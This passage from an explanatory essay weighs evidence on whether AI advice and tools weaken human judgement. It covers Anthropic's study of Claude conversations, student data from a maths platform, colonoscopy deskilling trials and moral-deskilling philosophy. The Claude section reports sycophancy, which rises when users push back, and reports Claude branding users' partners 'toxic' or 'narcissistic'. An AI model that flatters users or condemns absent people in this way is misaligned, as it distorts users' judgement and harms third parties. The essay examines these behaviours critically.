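| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The middle row adds up to about one conversation in 50 with some potential to distort value judgements, and in most of those the potential was mild. These averages include many conversations about programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

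Users usually sought Claude's judgment without being pushed, asking questions such as "am I wrong?". Claude often responded by judging someone outside the conversation, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and users rarely objected.

In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it. In one summary, users write, "I should have listened to my own intuition." Of everything in the logs, this is closest to the worry that people override their intuitions, but a model wrote the quotation as an illustration to protect users' privacy, and it may not be anyone's exact words. People also sent messages they regretted long before chatbots existed, sometimes with a friend's help. Without a comparison group, the logs can't show whether Claude made this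 more common.

Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't her own. A transcript would probably reveal such a case only if the user later regretted it, because someone whose values had shifted would sincerely endorse the new ones.

They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average, which fits the experiments on flattering advice. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about its source. Moderate and severe potential became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late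 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude models rated conversations with Claude. The same flaw might lead a model to call somebody's partner toxic and then fail to flag the remark. The researchers compared the ratings with human labels and found that over 95% were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, since a rater that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer low numbers, but it published findings unflattering to its product. The researchers released their prompts so that others could try the method on other chatbots, though outsiders can't reread the original conversations.

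The guidance study has similar limits. A Claude model classified Claude's replies as sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Tests of models under pressure show a similar pattern. But users pushed back most often about relationships, where sycophancy was already common, so pushback may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

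### Word problems and graphs

People who stop making certain judgements for themselves may become worse at making them. This is easiest to check where answers are either right or wrong, as in school mathematics.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy the answer back within seconds. It is much harder to hand over a problem that involves reading and moving a graph on the screen. The researchers compared how long students spent on the two kinds of problem before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, using 3.2 million learning interactions and this model:

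average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × (1 for word problems, 0 for graphs) × (quarters since release)

The topic effect accounts for some topics being harder than others, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect both kinds of problem. For college students, β was −0.0284, so time on word problems fell by about 2.8% per quarter relative to graph problems. After eleven quarters, the total fall was 1 − e^(−0.0284 × 11), or about 27%. It was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, and there was no detectable change in Grade 5. On a college placement test, students also sped up on word problems when unsupervised, but not when supervised, so they hadn't simply become quicker at word problems.

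They also seemed to remember less. On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% over the eleven quarters, again relative to graph problems. For a student who would have had a 60% chance of being right, that is a drop to about 53%. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall in odds of 2% to 44%.

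On unsupervised tests, the odds went up. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that hardly anything except AI could explain this reversal. The reversal is strong evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests, but weaker evidence that using AI while studying caused the decline on supervised tests. If students had become worse readers after the pandemic, for example, they would have done worse on supervised word problems, while AI could still have raised their unsupervised scores. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

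They cite an experiment that makes their explanation more plausible. In 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that, among about 1,000 students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance during mathematics practice by 48% but lowered later scores on an exam without AI by 17%.

Rismanchian and colleagues describe the change in study habits as a sign of cognitive surrender, but that may be the wrong name for it. A student who pastes her homework into an AI system so that she can go out may know exactly what she is skipping, and she may have had no intuition about the answer to begin with.

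### Colonoscopies on days without AI

Spotting a growth in the bowel is closer to intuition, because an experienced doctor often recognises one at a glance. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who recognised infections in a similar way.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

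The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that trends over time, other changes in the mix of patients, and the season could also explain the drop. The average number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths, found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so it isn't clear that the doctors missed more of them.

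In a letter about the findings, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have redirected their skill. If the AI reliably points out growths, a doctor might concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skill of spotting growths themselves, which they need when the AI is off or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

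A Norwegian trial found no lasting drop in how often doctors detected a growth of at least 5 mm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
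| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept the ability to recognise growths but searched less hard because they were used to AI's help.

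### Practice in moral judgement

In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that people could lose moral skills too. She compared this with factory automation, which made the skills of machinists and artisans less valuable. In outline, her argument is:

1. Good moral judgement depends on skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation and finding a fitting response.
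2. People develop these skills by practising them.
3. Technology can take away opportunities to practise.
4. So technology can leave people with weaker moral skills.

Her examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots, but the argument applies easily to someone who asks a chatbot about every awkward situation at work. She thought technology could also strengthen moral skills.

Kahneman and Klein found that practice produces reliable intuitions only when people get good feedback. People often get very little feedback on their moral judgments. A manager might judge her staff for 30 years and become more confident but no more accurate. Some situations do provide feedback, though. If the office worker confronts her colleague and sees how much an unfair suspicion hurts, she may be slower to suspect the next person. She could miss that lesson if she let the chatbot write the accusation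 and sent it by email. But if the chatbot persuaded her to talk to her colleague first, she would get more practice.

There is very little direct evidence about any of this. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers, only 21 of them about AI. Those 21 relied overwhelmingly on self-reports and focused on abilities such as critical thinking and creativity. The reviewers searched only for negative effects and didn't assess the papers' quality, so the review can't show whether AI does more harm than good. They searched between July 2024 and August 2025, too early to include the newest work.

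Hills's account of moral understanding suggests a more direct test. Researchers could randomly assign some people to take their everyday dilemmas to a chatbot for six months and others to do without one. Both groups would then judge new cases alone, such as whether to report a colleague who submitted a taxi receipt twice by mistake, and explain why they decided as they did.

### What people say about AI and themselves

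Surveys about AI minds have usually asked the public about feeling rather than belief. In the 2023 round of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, about one in five American adults said that some existing AI systems were sentient. A person could think that a chatbot is sentient without thinking that it believes what it says, or the reverse.

People's opinions about what AI should do are also a poor guide to how they use it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans said AI should play no part in advising people about their faith in God. Yet some of Claude's users ask it for spiritual guidance. They may belong to the minority who approve, or they may disapprove in general but make an exception for themselves.

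Surveys are even weaker evidence when people have a reason to hide something. Rismanchian and colleagues note that large surveys found little or no difference between the share of high-school students who admitted to using AI dishonestly and the share who admitted to cheating before ChatGPT. In surveys designed to make such admissions easier, 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat. The ALEKS records suggest that study habits changed much more than the high-school surveys implied.

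It would be hard to learn from a survey whether AI has weakened people's intuition, even if they answered honestly. Krügel and colleagues' participants couldn't tell how much a single piece of advice had just affected them, so they would probably not notice a gradual change over a year. Conversation logs don't solve this problem, because someone who has lost confidence in their own judgement may type the same question, such as "What should I do?", as someone who never had any.
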